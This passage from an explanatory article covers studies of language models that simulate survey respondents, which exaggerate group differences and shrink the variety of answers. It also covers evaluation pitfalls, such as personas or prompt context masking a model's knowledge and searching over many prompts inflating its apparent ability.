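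Post-training helped by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agree, but the benefit shrank as people disagreed more. Hu and colleagues measure disagreement on a scale from 0, where everyone gives the same answer, to 1, where the answers are evenly split. Above about 0.8, base models did better than their post-trained versions. The summer question would score 0.88. Some of this pattern may come from the method, because the researchers read the base models' probabilities directly but asked the post-trained models for percentages.

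Comparing a model with a simple baseline can make its score look less impressive. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the age, sex, education and other details of real survey participants and asked for each person's answers. Their baseline was a table that looks up the most common answer among similar people. On American attitudes, the best models only tied with the baseline. On a survey of values in 63 countries, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline.

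The models' answers also made people look more typical of their groups than they are. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in how much Americans trust banks, but they explained up to about 67% in the models' answers. The problem was at least as bad in the larger models as in the smallest. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, also found that simulated participants exaggerate differences between groups and make some opinions look almost universal. Smith adds in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) that the estimates were especially unreliable for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

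Newer models still have this problem. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) tested models on 15 social science studies, using a standard measure of how strongly an experiment affects people. It divides the difference between two groups' averages by the spread of answers within the groups. If the averages are 5.0 and 5.5 and the spread is 1, the effect is 0.5. Simulated people with the same averages but a spread of only 0.25 would give an effect of 2, so a lack of variety makes an experiment's effect look much larger than it is.

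The average error on this measure was 0.80 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which the researchers adapted to build their simulator. It ranged from 1.25 to 3.90 for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. According to the paper, post-training makes the simulated people too alike. This is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the cause, because the models differ in many other ways and the Qwen model may have had post-training too.

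### When a weak answer hides a stronger ability

If a base model gets the question of what causes summer wrong, it may be predicting the answer of someone who would get it wrong. A tester can check this by keeping the question the same and changing who seems to be answering. Suppose the model gives the correct answer, the Earth's tilt, a probability of 30% after a street survey and 97% after the heading of an astronomy textbook. The network had the information both times, and the low figure reflected the people in the survey. If the probability stays low after the textbook heading and after several examples of correct answers on other subjects, it is more likely that the model lacks the information.

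Assistants need the same check when their instructions tell them to play a character. Someone who tested GPT-4.5 through the slang-using persona from the Turing test could easily underestimate its knowledge. Sometimes a tester can also change the network directly, as Karvonen did with the chess network's estimate of the players' skill.

Searching for a better prompt can also make a model look more capable than it is. Suppose a model is guessing on ten yes-or-no questions. With any one prompt, it has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight right. If a tester tries 20 prompts and the results are independent, the chance that at least one reaches eight is about two thirds. Testers should therefore choose the prompt on one set of questions and measure the model's ability on another. They should also report how many prompts they tried, so readers can judge how much a failure counts against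 the model.
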